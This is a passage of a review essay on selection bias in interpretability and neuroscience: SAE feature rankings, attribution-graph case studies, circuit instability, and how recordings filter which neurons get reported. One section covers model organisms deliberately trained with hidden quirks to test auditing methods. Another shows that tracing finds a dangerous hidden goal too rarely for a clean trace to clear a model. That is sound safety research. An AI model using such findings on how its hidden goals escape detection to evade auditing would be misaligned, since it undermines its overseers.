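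Removing one of these features leaves the others' sideways parts uncanceled, which disturbs the rest of the network. When Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top feature in four models, this caused 88% to 100% of the damage. The features therefore ranked as important largely because of how the SAE had divided up one direction, not because each did a distinct job in the network.

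The dominant direction also distorts measures of reconstruction. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variation in activations. But only about 0.11% of the variation lies outside the dominant direction, and the SAEs missed a third of that.

For an existing SAE, a simple remedy is to exclude from the ranking any feature that points even slightly along the dominant direction. This removed less than 4% of features, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 had counterparts in other SAEs. Delisle and Tan also trained new SAEs on activations without that direction. In Pythia-1.4B, the most important features of the new SAEs were easier to describe. Their average score on an automatic test, where guessing would score 0.50, rose from 0.55 to 0.73. When the two models that wrote and tested the descriptions swapped roles, it rose from 0.67 to 0.74. But scores fell in two of the eight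 models that Delisle and Tan studied.

Better selection also made it easier to change a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 features. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With the corrected ranking, it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively.

The problem doesn't affect every model or every SAE. In two Gemma models, where the dominant direction accounts for 70% to 78% of the variation, 87% and 92% of the top features recurred without any correction. SAEs that penalize the total size of the activations, like those of Bricken and colleagues, were also largely unaffected. The penalty discourages them from rebuilding one direction out of several partly aligned features, because that takes larger activations.

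The ablation method also matters. When Delisle and Tan replaced each GPT-2 feature's activation with other values it takes when it fires, instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 features recurred, but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B. Across all the features in an SAE, the more important ones were slightly more likely to recur. Failures to recur were concentrated at the very top of the ranking, where researchers usually look for examples.

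## Judging case studies of single prompts, circuits and test models

Many recent papers go beyond single units and explain how units work together on one prompt or across one task. The researchers choose a prompt, a task or a whole model as their example, so readers have to judge how far the explanation applies to other prompts, tasks or models.

### Tracing one answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, arrived at its answers to individual prompts. They used attribution graphs, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set out in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features active on one prompt, with arrows that show how strongly each feature affected later features and the output. The team made each graph in six steps:

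1. They built a replacement model, in which a transcoder with 30 million features stands in for the network's neurons.
2. They corrected the replacement for the prompt by adding "error nodes", which make up the difference from the real model, and by copying the real model's attention.
3. They picked an output token and calculated how much each feature contributed to it.
4. They pruned away features and arrows that contributed little.
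5. They grouped features with related meanings by hand, named the groups and drew a simpler diagram.
6. They suppressed or injected groups of features in the real model to see whether its output changed as the diagram predicted.

Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the graph doesn't explain why attention moved information from one token to another. Researchers are also free to choose which prompt and output token to study, how much to prune, which features to group together and how strongly to intervene. Lindsey and colleagues limited this freedom by fixing their labels and groups before they measured the interventions. They also tried to settle on each case before running its validation experiments, so that they would not select cases because they passed.

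The choice of prompt probably matters most. The team got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published success cases, which they describe as "existence proofs" and "undoubtedly a biased sample". This rough figure is useful because few papers give one. But it covers only prompts the team thought worth trying, so the rate for ordinary prompts could be quite different.

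### From Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It could identify Texas first or use a memorized link between the two cities, and the graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", but other connections ran directly from Dallas to Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

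This is strong evidence that a Texas step exists on this prompt and affects the answer. It doesn't show how much the answer normally depends on that step compared with the shortcut, or how often the model handles other questions this way. To support a claim about typical behavior, researchers would need to define a population of two-step questions, sample from it at random, and set a rule in advance for deciding when an intermediate step is present.

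Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, came fairly close to this with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They traced 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country, and had a language model, GPT-5 mini, do the grouping that people usually do by hand. GPT-5 mini found a group of features for the right state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. The researchers checked the other three and found that it had missed the features in two and that the third had none.

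GPT-5 mini could see the question, so it may have been too ready to label a doubtful group "Texas". This is less of a worry because suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the correct answer and amplifying them raised it. The Dallas example therefore seems representative of questions of this form, at least in Gemma. But these questions are a narrow population, and two-step questions about capitals are a standard example in the field.

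Patel and colleagues also looked for interesting graphs without a question in mind. They traced 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, used a language model to narrow the graphs down to ten, reviewed those and presented two. In one, the model predicted "Fork" after "the highway begins to follow the North", and many active features concerned rivers although the text had not mentioned water. Readers know that the two graphs came from 1,000, but they can't conclude that such behavior occurs in 0.2% of snippets, because no person reviewed the other 990 graphs.

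### The rabbit poem

In the best-known case in the Claude study, the model completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the newline token, before the second line began, although they had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Suppressing both words and injecting "green" changed the final word only when they did so at the newline.

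The experiments on this poem support the claim that, on this prompt, the model represented a rhyme in advance and that this representation affected the line. The evidence on other poems is weaker, because the team found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned.

The researchers also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. With 25 poems, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 84%. The count may include near matches, since one of the listed successes ends in "hare". The result shows that the intervention usually works on poems nobody picked by hand, but not that the model usually plans, because the researchers supplied the plan.

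According to Neuronpedia, several groups have since re-implemented attribution graphs, and researchers have used them to study planning in open models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and must also shape the words leading up to it so that it fits (backward planning).

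Hanna and Ameisen gave 985 first lines to Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model. The larger models typically wrote most of the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, they retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line. When the researchers replaced that sound with another, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so there was some forward planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so there was little sign of backward planning. In a few couplets, the largest model seemed to prepare a short phrase such as "in the night".

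In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the newline experiment on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. The test covered 8,640 lines, some of them without any intervention. In Gemma 2 2B, a word injected at the newline became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 lines, but the rhyme at the end of the line did not change to match it. Jacopin then copied the model's entire state at the newline from an almost identical poem with a different rhyme, a test that needs no transcoder. The line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that chance could explain.

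Jacopin estimates that these models are hundreds of times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the study used a different method to find features. Jacopin therefore treats the result as a limit on where the finding applies, not as a refutation. The study also shows that results can depend heavily on which feature is picked by hand. In one model, injecting a different feature for the same purpose raised the effect from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold, but the probability of the injected word was still only 0.009.

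Size could plausibly explain the difference. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used simple classifiers to look for information about upcoming text in 1,200 couplets.

In Gemma 3, the newline's advantage over the first word of the next line grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. As with the sentiment neuron, this doesn't show that the model uses the information. Models of similar size also differ. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night", which also fires on the newline where the model could plan a rhyme, but a similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fire there.

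The rabbit poem may therefore be a fair example of what larger models sometimes do, but it does not represent small ones well. Jacopin notes that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the original experiment from end to end, because the model and its transcoder are proprietary.

### Discoveries as a test of the tool

Lindsey and colleagues argue that qualitative investigations are "the best judge of a method's value", just as a microscope is judged by what scientists discover with it. This defense works only if the discoveries hold up under other tests and would have been hard to make without the method.

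The interventions partly meet the first condition. They use the same features as the graph, but the graph doesn't determine what the real model will write. The team acknowledges that its way of intervening guarantees that some effects on other features will agree with the graph, so it gives most weight to changes in the output. The evidence on the second condition is weaker. The researchers report that many results surprised them, including the planned rhyme, but they did not preregister their hypotheses or make a blinded comparison. In a fairer test, one group would write down its guesses and check them with simpler tools while another group used the graphs.

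The defense is reasonable for a tool that generates hypotheses. When a graph works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, so the method is useful even if it succeeds on only a quarter of prompts. The defense doesn't apply to safety checks, where finding nothing has to count as evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and a 25% chance that tracing would reveal such a goal if it existed. Finding nothing lowers the 10% only to 7.7% (0.075 ÷ 0.975). Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that such a result could justify only a very modest change of opinion.

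### What an average can hide

Testing many prompts avoids reliance on a single case, but the average can mislead too. Suppose researchers amplify a feature on 100 prompts. On 20 of them, the probability of the correct answer rises by 0.60, and on the other 80 it falls by 0.05. The average change is:

(20 × 0.60 − 80 × 0.05) ÷ 100 = +0.08

The intervention helps on average but does harm on 80% of prompts. A significance test would not reveal this, because the average is about three standard errors above zero. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If only 5 of the 100 prompts were of the kind that benefits, it would be about −0.02.

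*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes two real cases. In the first, a model performed a standard task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". An SAE feature seemed important for the whole task but was involved only when the names came in the other order ("When John and Mary…"). In the second, an attempt to steer a model's answers about gun rights moved the average smoothly in the intended direction, but a significant fraction of the individual answers moved the opposite way.

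The note recommends reporting the variance along with the average. In the example above, the standard deviation of 0.26 would be a warning, though the share of prompts that improved (20%) is easier to understand. Looking for subgroups afterwards is risky, because some will look meaningful by chance.

A circuit is a set of connected components that supposedly carries out one task. Researchers usually find it by averaging each connection's importance over a set of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumes the model uses a single mechanism for all the prompts. If the model handles some prompts one way and the rest another way, the procedure still returns one circuit.

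### Whether circuits hold up

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits against three ideals. The circuit alone should do the task as well as the full model, the rest of the model should retain nothing relevant to the task, and the circuit should have no unnecessary connections. Two circuits that researchers had deliberately built into models passed all three tests. The four that researchers had discovered in trained models did worse:

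| Discovered circuit | Matches the full model | Leaves nothing relevant behind | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming variables in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Completing "John gave an apple to" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year than the one given | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the circuit for years, and about 20% of those in the circuit for names, with little effect on how closely either circuit matched the model. These tests are demanding, and all four circuits matched the model much better than random circuits of the same size. So the published diagrams showed real structure in the model, although they were not exact.

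A circuit can also change when researchers repeat the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this on three tasks and three models with the Jaccard index. This is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. When they drew new sets of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, the average index was 0.56. At that value, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. The index was 0.79 for newly generated prompts and 0.80 for paraphrased ones. Resampling with repeats leaves fewer distinct prompts, which may be why it gave the lowest figure.

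Changing the analysis settings could matter far more. In one model, two sets of settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the task with years. The circuits shared only three connections (an index of 0.086), yet each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs. A paper could have presented either one as the circuit for the task. The settings also produced very different circuits for the task with names, but those disagreed with the model on about 70% of inputs or more, so none of them was a good explanation.

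Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the connections' effects exactly in GPT-2, a typical connection's effect still varied across prompts by about half its average. The faster estimates that most studies use varied even more. The team tentatively suggests that researchers resample their prompts at least 100 times and call a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8.

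A circuit can be stable across prompts and still be uninformative. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on six tasks, in five models. When they built circuits from large components, such as whole blocks of neurons, a median of 89% of the components in each prompt's circuit recurred in at least half the prompts. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. When they used single neurons, the circuits were specific to their tasks, but the median share that recurred was only 3.9%.

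Li and Subramani also compared two common methods of finding circuits. The large-component circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks had an index of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

Some evidence suggests that there is a stable core despite these differences. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how a model represents concepts such as toxicity on 100 prompts, and found that the graphs shared a core of features but differed outside it. The core was less pronounced for reasoning than for toxicity or sentiment. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that connections shared by circuits from different inputs acted at nearly the same places in the text. This is reassuring about the shared connections, but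 the finding does not cover the others. A diagram could show the difference by giving the percentage of prompts or resamples in which each connection appears.

### Choosing a test model

Researchers also train models, called model organisms, to have a particular quirk, so that they can test whether an interpretability method finds something they know is there. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) investigated how much the result depends on how the quirk was trained in.

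They used three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They trained each quirk into two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, by seven methods. These included training on example conversations, on documents that mention the quirk indirectly, and on pairs of better and worse answers. One method added the quirk to the data originally used for OLMo's preference training, which is closer to how a real quirk might arise. With some extra versions, there were 61 models in total. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, because a stronger quirk would be easier to find.

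One of the four interpretability methods was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its success still varied widely between models with the same quirk, and the training method that made one quirk easiest to find often did not do so for another. The more realistic training usually produced some of the models whose quirks were hardest to find.

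The team also trained 96 "student" models on the outputs of other models, most of which already had a quirk. The oracle identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on students of trained models, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. For students of models trained on pairs of answers, it succeeded in 5.6% of attempts. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style that makes a quirk easier to find, and that students don't pick it up.

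A benchmark with only one kind of training could therefore make the same method look fairly good or almost useless, depending on which kind it used. Chance in training seems to explain little of this, because changing the order of the data hardly affected the results, but the team checked this only for the cake quirk, which was hard to find anyway. Mixing in unrelated text, a common way to make test models more realistic, did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons with the oracle, it lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

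Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on models that were trained in several ways, including student models, and that show their quirks equally often. Their own models are very small and have harmless quirks, so the percentages may not apply to larger models or to behavior such as deception.

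## How the neurons reported in neuroscience are selected

Neuroscientists faced the problem of selected examples decades before interpretability researchers did. Their best-known results describe single brain cells that respond to an edge at a particular angle or a tone of a particular pitch. A cell has to pass several filters before it appears in a paper. Some filters come from the recording equipment and don't apply to artificial networks, but others come from choices that interpretability researchers also have to make.

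### Recording from one cell

A neuron in the brain sends signals as spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. Its firing rate, in spikes per second, is roughly equivalent to activation in an artificial network. In the classic method, a researcher lowers a thin metal electrode into the brain until the tip is close enough to a cell to pick up its spikes. Newer silicon probes have many contacts and record from many cells at once. Neither tool can detect a cell that doesn't fire during the recording.

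The filters come in this order:

1. The electrode picks up large and active cells more easily than small or quiet ones.
2. The experimenter moves the electrode and changes the stimulus until a cell responds.
3. The software that separates one cell's spikes from another's loses cells with few spikes.
4. The analysis keeps the cells that count as responsive.
5. The figure shows the clearest of those.

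### Large cells and busy cells

For *More than expected* (2024), Sun, Killian and Pezaris recorded neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus of three monkeys. This nucleus relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex. Its small-bodied (parvocellular) neurons outnumber its large-bodied (magnocellular) ones by about 8 to 1, but among the recorded units with narrow spikes, the ratio was only about 1.5 to 1. If the electrodes caused the whole gap, a large cell was about five times as likely to be in the sample as a small one. Part of the gap may come from the classification, because the team counted a unit as magnocellular whenever its response to color didn't put it in another class.

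Quiet cells are harder to study because researchers need a way to find them that doesn't depend on spikes. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* (Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador, 2008) used cell-attached recording, in which the tip of a glass electrode touches the cell. The contact shows that a cell is there, even if it hardly ever fires. The researchers recorded 145 cells in the auditory cortex of awake rats while playing tones, and groups of 22 to 27 cells while playing sweeps, bursts of noise or natural sounds. They didn't adjust the sounds to suit any cell.

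Half the cells did not change their firing in response to any sound. At any instant, a typical sound strongly drove fewer than 5% of cells, raising their firing by more than 20 spikes per second, or one extra spike in 50 milliseconds. The busiest 16% of cells produced half of the spikes fired in silence, so each of them was about five times as likely as each of the others to be the source of a given spike. A researcher who lowers an electrode and stops at the first spikes will tend to find busy cells.

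The 5% figure describes a single moment, so cells in the other 95% may respond strongly at other times or to other sounds. Cell-attached recording also favors cells that are easy to attach to, which could bias the figure if those cells fire unusually often or rarely.

Silicon probes also appear to miss many neurons. In mouse visual cortex, *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021) found an average of 116 units per probe that looked like excitatory neurons, which make other cells more likely to fire. If a probe detects cells up to 50 micrometers away, this implies about 42,000 neurons per cubic millimeter, less than half the known density of about 90,000. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed distance, because the sampled volume grows with the square of that distance. If the distance were 34 micrometers, the same 116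 units would match the known density, and the probes would be missing no cells.

### Searching until something responds

In the classic procedure, the researcher presents a search stimulus, such as a moving bar of light, while advancing the electrode, and stops when a cell responds. The researcher then adjusts the stimulus to make that cell respond as strongly as possible. Much of the foundational work on vision used stimuli tuned by hand in this way, according to *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*. This is a sensible way to learn what one cell prefers, but readers can't tell how common such cells are unless the researcher also counts the cells passed over.

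Sun and colleagues largely avoided searching in this way. They showed the monkeys colored noise and tried to map each unit's receptive field, the part of the visual scene that affects its firing. They could not find one for 75 of 303 units (25%), although about 65% of those still fired more when the noise appeared. The share without a receptive field was 9% with coarse noise and 30% with fine noise, which has less contrast, so some of these units may have needed a stronger stimulus. But the team included such a unit only if another unit on the same channel had a receptive field, so the true share could be higher than 25%.

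Sun and colleagues cite an argument that recording with single electrodes and a search stimulus favors "user-preferred neurons". The argument is plausible, but their data don't directly support it. They found units without a receptive field more often with single electrodes (21 of 48) than with multichannel ones, perhaps because the single electrodes were sharper and had different electrical properties.

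### Sorting the spikes

An electrode often picks up spikes from several nearby cells. Spike-sorting software separates the cells, mainly by the shape of their spikes. It needs enough spikes from each cell to learn that shape, so it can miss a cell that rarely fires or merge it with a neighbor.

De Preter, Leimer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative analysis of spike-sorters in large-scale brainstem recordings*, ran five spike-sorting programs on the same 25-minute recordings from six rats. They discarded units with fewer than 500 spikes, or about one every three seconds. Some cells in the rat auditory cortex fired less than once in 100 seconds without sound, which would give fewer than 15 spikes in 25 minutes and put them below that cutoff.

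After this and two other quality checks, 671 different units remained from the five programs. Only 69 (10%) were found by all five programs, and 487 (73%) were found by only one. The researchers then inspected the units by hand and kept 248, including 75% of those found by all five programs but only 22% of those found by one. Many of the units found by one program were therefore probably sorting errors, not real cells that the other four had missed.

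The inspection also changed the mix of units. In this part of the brainstem, which regulates pain, some cells fire a burst when the rat pulls its paw away from heat, others pause, and others don't change. On average, inspection removed about 64% of the units that fitted none of these classes but about 35% of those that fitted one. The researchers judged units on recording quality, not on class, so the lost units may have been mostly noise. But some could have been real cells with irregular behavior, and the study can't show how many.

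Many researchers also require a minimum recording length or number of spikes (van der Heijden, Brown and Sillitoe, 2022, *Influence of data sampling methods on the representation of neural spiking activity*). A low minimum can also distort measurements of firing. In one set of cells from the cerebellum of awake mice, firing looked less variable in recordings of 10 to 50 seconds than in two-minute recordings of the same cells.

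### What counts as a response

The Allen Institute for Brain Science tried to avoid hand-tuned stimuli by showing the same set of images and films to many mice. Its survey covers more than 63,000 neurons in six areas of the visual cortex. It used two-photon calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters them during spiking. The neurons are visible under the microscope even when they are not spiking.

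De Vries and colleagues reported in 2020 that only about 10% of the imaged neurons responded reliably to all four kinds of stimulus (moving stripes, still stripes, photographs and film clips). The largest group did not respond reliably to any of them. Siegle and colleagues, who worked on the same project, wrote that this suggests classical models describe many neurons in mouse visual cortex poorly.

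But when Siegle and colleagues repeated the analysis on recordings from silicon probes, about 40% of units responded reliably to all four, and no units fell into the group that responded to none. Both analyses counted a response as reliable if it occurred on at least 25% of trials. When the team raised this threshold to 40% for the probes, the results looked much like those from imaging. So the 10% depends partly on the recording method and the threshold, and can't be read as the share of neurons that fit the standard models.

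Siegle and colleagues compared 41,578 imaged neurons with 11,030 recorded by probes to find out how much of the difference came from the probes' bias toward active cells. They removed the least active imaged neurons step by step. The two methods' measurements of how reliably neurons responded to moving stripes matched best when only the most active 39% of imaged neurons remained in the primary visual cortex, and only the most active 7% in another visual area.

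Activity bias could therefore explain the gap in responsiveness. But the researchers chose the cutoffs that gave the best match, and in one area the probes would have to miss 93% of neurons, far more than the density estimate suggests. The gap also narrowed when they kept only probe units with no detectable spikes from neighboring cells, so mixed signals probably explain some of it.

Activity bias did not explain the other main difference, that imaged neurons seemed more selective. Removing the quiet ones widened this gap. The gap shrank when Siegle and colleagues converted the probes' spikes into the calcium signals that those spikes would have produced. For moving stripes, it fell from 0.41 to 0.14 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Calcium signals exaggerate bursts of spikes and often miss isolated ones, which makes a neuron look more selective. Imaging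 therefore avoids the electrodes' bias toward active neurons but introduces a bias toward apparent selectivity. The two methods agreed well on which stimuli neurons preferred, such as the direction or speed of the stripes.

### Selecting and measuring with the same data

Even a fair recording can give a false result if researchers use the same data to select cells and to measure the effect in them. This is called circular analysis, or double dipping, and neuroscientists often cite Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009) on it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of a treatment that doesn't change the average firing rate of a group of neurons. If researchers split the neurons by how active they were before the treatment, the less active ones seem to speed up and the more active ones seem to slow down, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern without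 any treatment.

The usual test for a responsive cell can be circular too. Siegle and colleagues counted a neuron as responsive to moving stripes if it fired significantly more than at rest, at the 5% level, on at least a quarter of the trials with its preferred pattern. There were 40 patterns with 15 trials each, so four significant trials were enough. If a neuron ignores the stripes and its trials are independent, it has about a 0.5% chance of reaching four with any one pattern. But the researchers identified its preferred pattern from the same trials. With 40 patterns, the chance that at least one qualifies is about 20%:

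1 − (1 − 0.0055)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.20

This is an upper limit, because the preferred pattern is the one with the largest average response, which isn't always the one with the most significant trials. The rule was the same for both recording methods, so it could have inflated the share of responsive neurons in both, but it doesn't explain why their results differed.

The standard remedy, as with autointerpretability scores, is to select with one part of the data and measure with another. If researchers picked the preferred pattern from one set of trials and tested it on 15 new ones, the chance of a false positive would return to about 0.5%. Another remedy is to avoid selection. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of human memory, looked for connections across the whole brain instead of only in regions with increased activity. The regions with the largest increases were almost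 absent from the networks it found, so selecting by activity would have given a very different result.

Splitting the data works only if researchers set one part aside before they look at it. Double dipping often happens gradually. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they no longer know which came first.

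### The cell in the figure

Authors usually have room to show only a few of the cells that remain. The review *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini and colleagues, 2005) has a figure showing how well a simple model predicts the responses of one cell in a ferret's visual cortex to 500 photographs. The correlation between predicted and actual responses is 0.73. This was the best-predicted cell in the original study, which the review mentions in the text but not in the figure.

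Olshausen's *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* plots a model's predictions against the actual responses of 20 cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) of anesthetized cats shown film clips. The correlations range from 0.03 to 0.79, with a median of about 0.28. A correlation of 0.79 means that the model explains about 62% of the variation in a cell's responses, and 0.28 means about 8%. A figure showing only the best cell would therefore have shown the model explaining about eight times as much variation as it did for a typical cell. Even these correlations are somewhat inflated, because the researchers adjusted four of the model's settings to fit the same responses it was meant to predict.

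Definitions can also hide a model's failures. The model in both examples is meant for "simple cells", and part of the original definition of a simple cell is that a map of its receptive field predicts its responses. Carandini and colleagues point out that, if researchers took this literally, "any problematic neuron must be a complex cell". The model would then succeed for every simple cell, even if it described only a small share of the visual cortex.

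### How Olshausen and Field reached 85%

Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to estimate how much of V1 researchers understand, in a 2004 book chapter that they developed into a 2005 article, *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* Olshausen's slides for the chapter list five problems with the field:

- **Biased sampling:** researchers record mostly from large, responsive and active neurons.
- **Biased stimuli:** they use bars, spots and stripes, although even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of gray has more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions.
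- **Biased theories:** the pressure to tell a story encourages them to show where a theory works, not where it fails.
- **Context:** neurons depend heavily on one another. Less than 5% of the excitatory input to V1's main input layer comes directly from the lateral geniculate nucleus.
- **Natural scenes:** standard models predict responses to them poorly.

The estimate starts with the neurons that recordings miss. Olshausen puts these at 5–10% because of small spikes, another 5–10% because they don't respond to the stimuli, and 50–60% because they fire too rarely. These add up to between 60% and 80%. After allowing for some overlap, the slides give 40% as a "generous" estimate of the share that researchers have adequately sampled. For those neurons, models explain 30–40% of the variation in responses. The share of V1 that researchers understand is then:

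0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14

That leaves about 85% unexplained.

The largest number in this calculation, the 50–60% of neurons that fire too rarely, comes from an assumption about how firing rates vary. If they follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the share of neurons below a threshold θ is 1 − e^(−θ/m). With a mean of 4 spikes per second, one of the two values in the slides, researchers would miss 50–60% of neurons if the threshold were about 3 or 3.5 spikes per second. With a mean of 1, they would miss the same share at a threshold below 1 spike per second.

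Later evidence on the share of neurons that recordings miss is mixed. Hromádka and colleagues found a median rate of 2.8 spikes per second without sound, so a method would also have needed a threshold close to 3 spikes per second to miss half of their cells. That threshold is about eight times the minimum rate that De Preter and colleagues used, which suggests that current methods miss fewer quiet cells than the estimate assumed. But the density calculation for silicon probes implies that the probes miss about 53% of excitatory neurons. These studies cover different brain regions and species, so neither establishes the share for V1.

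Multiplying the two shares also assumes that researchers understand nothing about the missing neurons. If those neurons behaved like the recorded ones, the result would be about 35% instead of 14%. Variation explained is also only a rough measure of understanding. Carandini and colleagues, who include Olshausen, caution that the failure of a simple linear model doesn't mean researchers have failed to understand the visual cortex as a whole. The 85% is better read as an illustration of how quickly two moderate gaps combine than as a measurement.

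### The same filters in artificial networks

Researchers who study an artificial network can read the exact activation of every neuron on any input without having to find the neuron first, even if it never fires. This removes the selection caused by recording equipment, but researchers' choices still affect which neurons are reported.

| Filter | Recording from a brain | Studying an artificial network |
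|---|---|---|
| Size and activity | Electrodes favor large, busy cells | None, because software reads every unit |
| Stimulus | Researchers adjust it until a cell responds | Researchers choose a dataset or search for a concept |
| Sorting | Software misses or merges quiet cells | None for neurons, but SAE training determines which features exist |
| Analysis | Researchers require a minimum number of spikes or a reliable response | Researchers require a minimum number of firings or a high score |
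| Figure | Authors choose the clearest cells | Authors choose the clearest units |

SAE features only partly avoid the sorting problem. SAEs trained with different seeds often split up a layer's activations differently, much as the five sorting programs gave different results for the rats' recordings. Researchers can check a spike-sorting result by recording from one of the physical cells with another method, but SAE features have no physical counterpart to check against.

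Researchers can also count what the remaining filters remove much more easily in artificial networks than in brains. Interpretability researchers who exclude features that rarely fire can report exactly how many they excluded, whereas neuroscientists can only estimate how many cells an electrode missed. Anyone with access to the network and the SAE can then examine the excluded features.

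## The dispute in neuroscience over what single neurons can tell

Neuroscientists disagree about how much they could learn from even a fair sample of the brain's neurons. Some think that describing what each cell responds to would explain much of how the brain works. Others think the information lies in patterns across many cells, so descriptions of individual cells will miss it, however good they are.

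### Barlow's neuron doctrine

The British neuroscientist Horace Barlow made the classic case for single neurons in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), where he summarized it in five "dogmas". One is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with the fewest possible active neurons. Another is that perception corresponds to activity in a small number of high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word.

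If Barlow was right, a list of what each high-level cell responds to would be close to a dictionary of perception. His view is less extreme than the idea of a "grandmother cell", which responds to one person or thing and nothing else. In his view, a few word-like cells firing together can represent a scene, so the brain doesn't need a separate cell for every scene.

### The Jennifer Aniston cell

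The most famous evidence for such cells comes from Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They recorded from eight people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The cells were in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The team then showed three to eight different views of each person or thing that had made at least one unit respond.

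They recorded 993 units, of which 343 seemed to be single cells and 650 were mixtures of neighboring cells:

- 132 units (13%) responded to at least one picture.
- 51 (5%) responded to different pictures of the same person, landmark, animal or object.
- 8 (under 1%) responded to a person or object and also to its written name, though three of the 21 sessions did not test names.

One cell fired for all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself. It did not fire for pictures of her with Brad Pitt, or for the other people and things among the 87 pictures. Another cell fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the words "Halle Berry", but not for other images of Catwoman. A photograph and a written name have almost no visual features in common, so the second cell's response to both is strong evidence that some cells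 respond to who someone is.

Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things. Six of those eight were mixtures of cells, so some may have been two cells with one preference each. The paper's supplement, *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, describes a unit on the same wire as the Aniston cell that responded to the basketball player Kobe Bryant, among other images. Poor spike sorting would have merged it with the Aniston cell into one unit that responded to both celebrities.

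### How many things one cell responds to

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not think the cells they had found were grandmother cells, which would respond to only one person or thing. One reason was that they had found pictures that activated the cells in sessions of about half an hour. They would have been very lucky to show a patient the only thing a cell responded to.

Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people, places and objects, and researchers show pictures of 100 of them, chosen at random, while recording from 50 cells.

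| Things each cell responds to | Chance that one cell responds to any of the 100 pictures | Expected number of responsive cells out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
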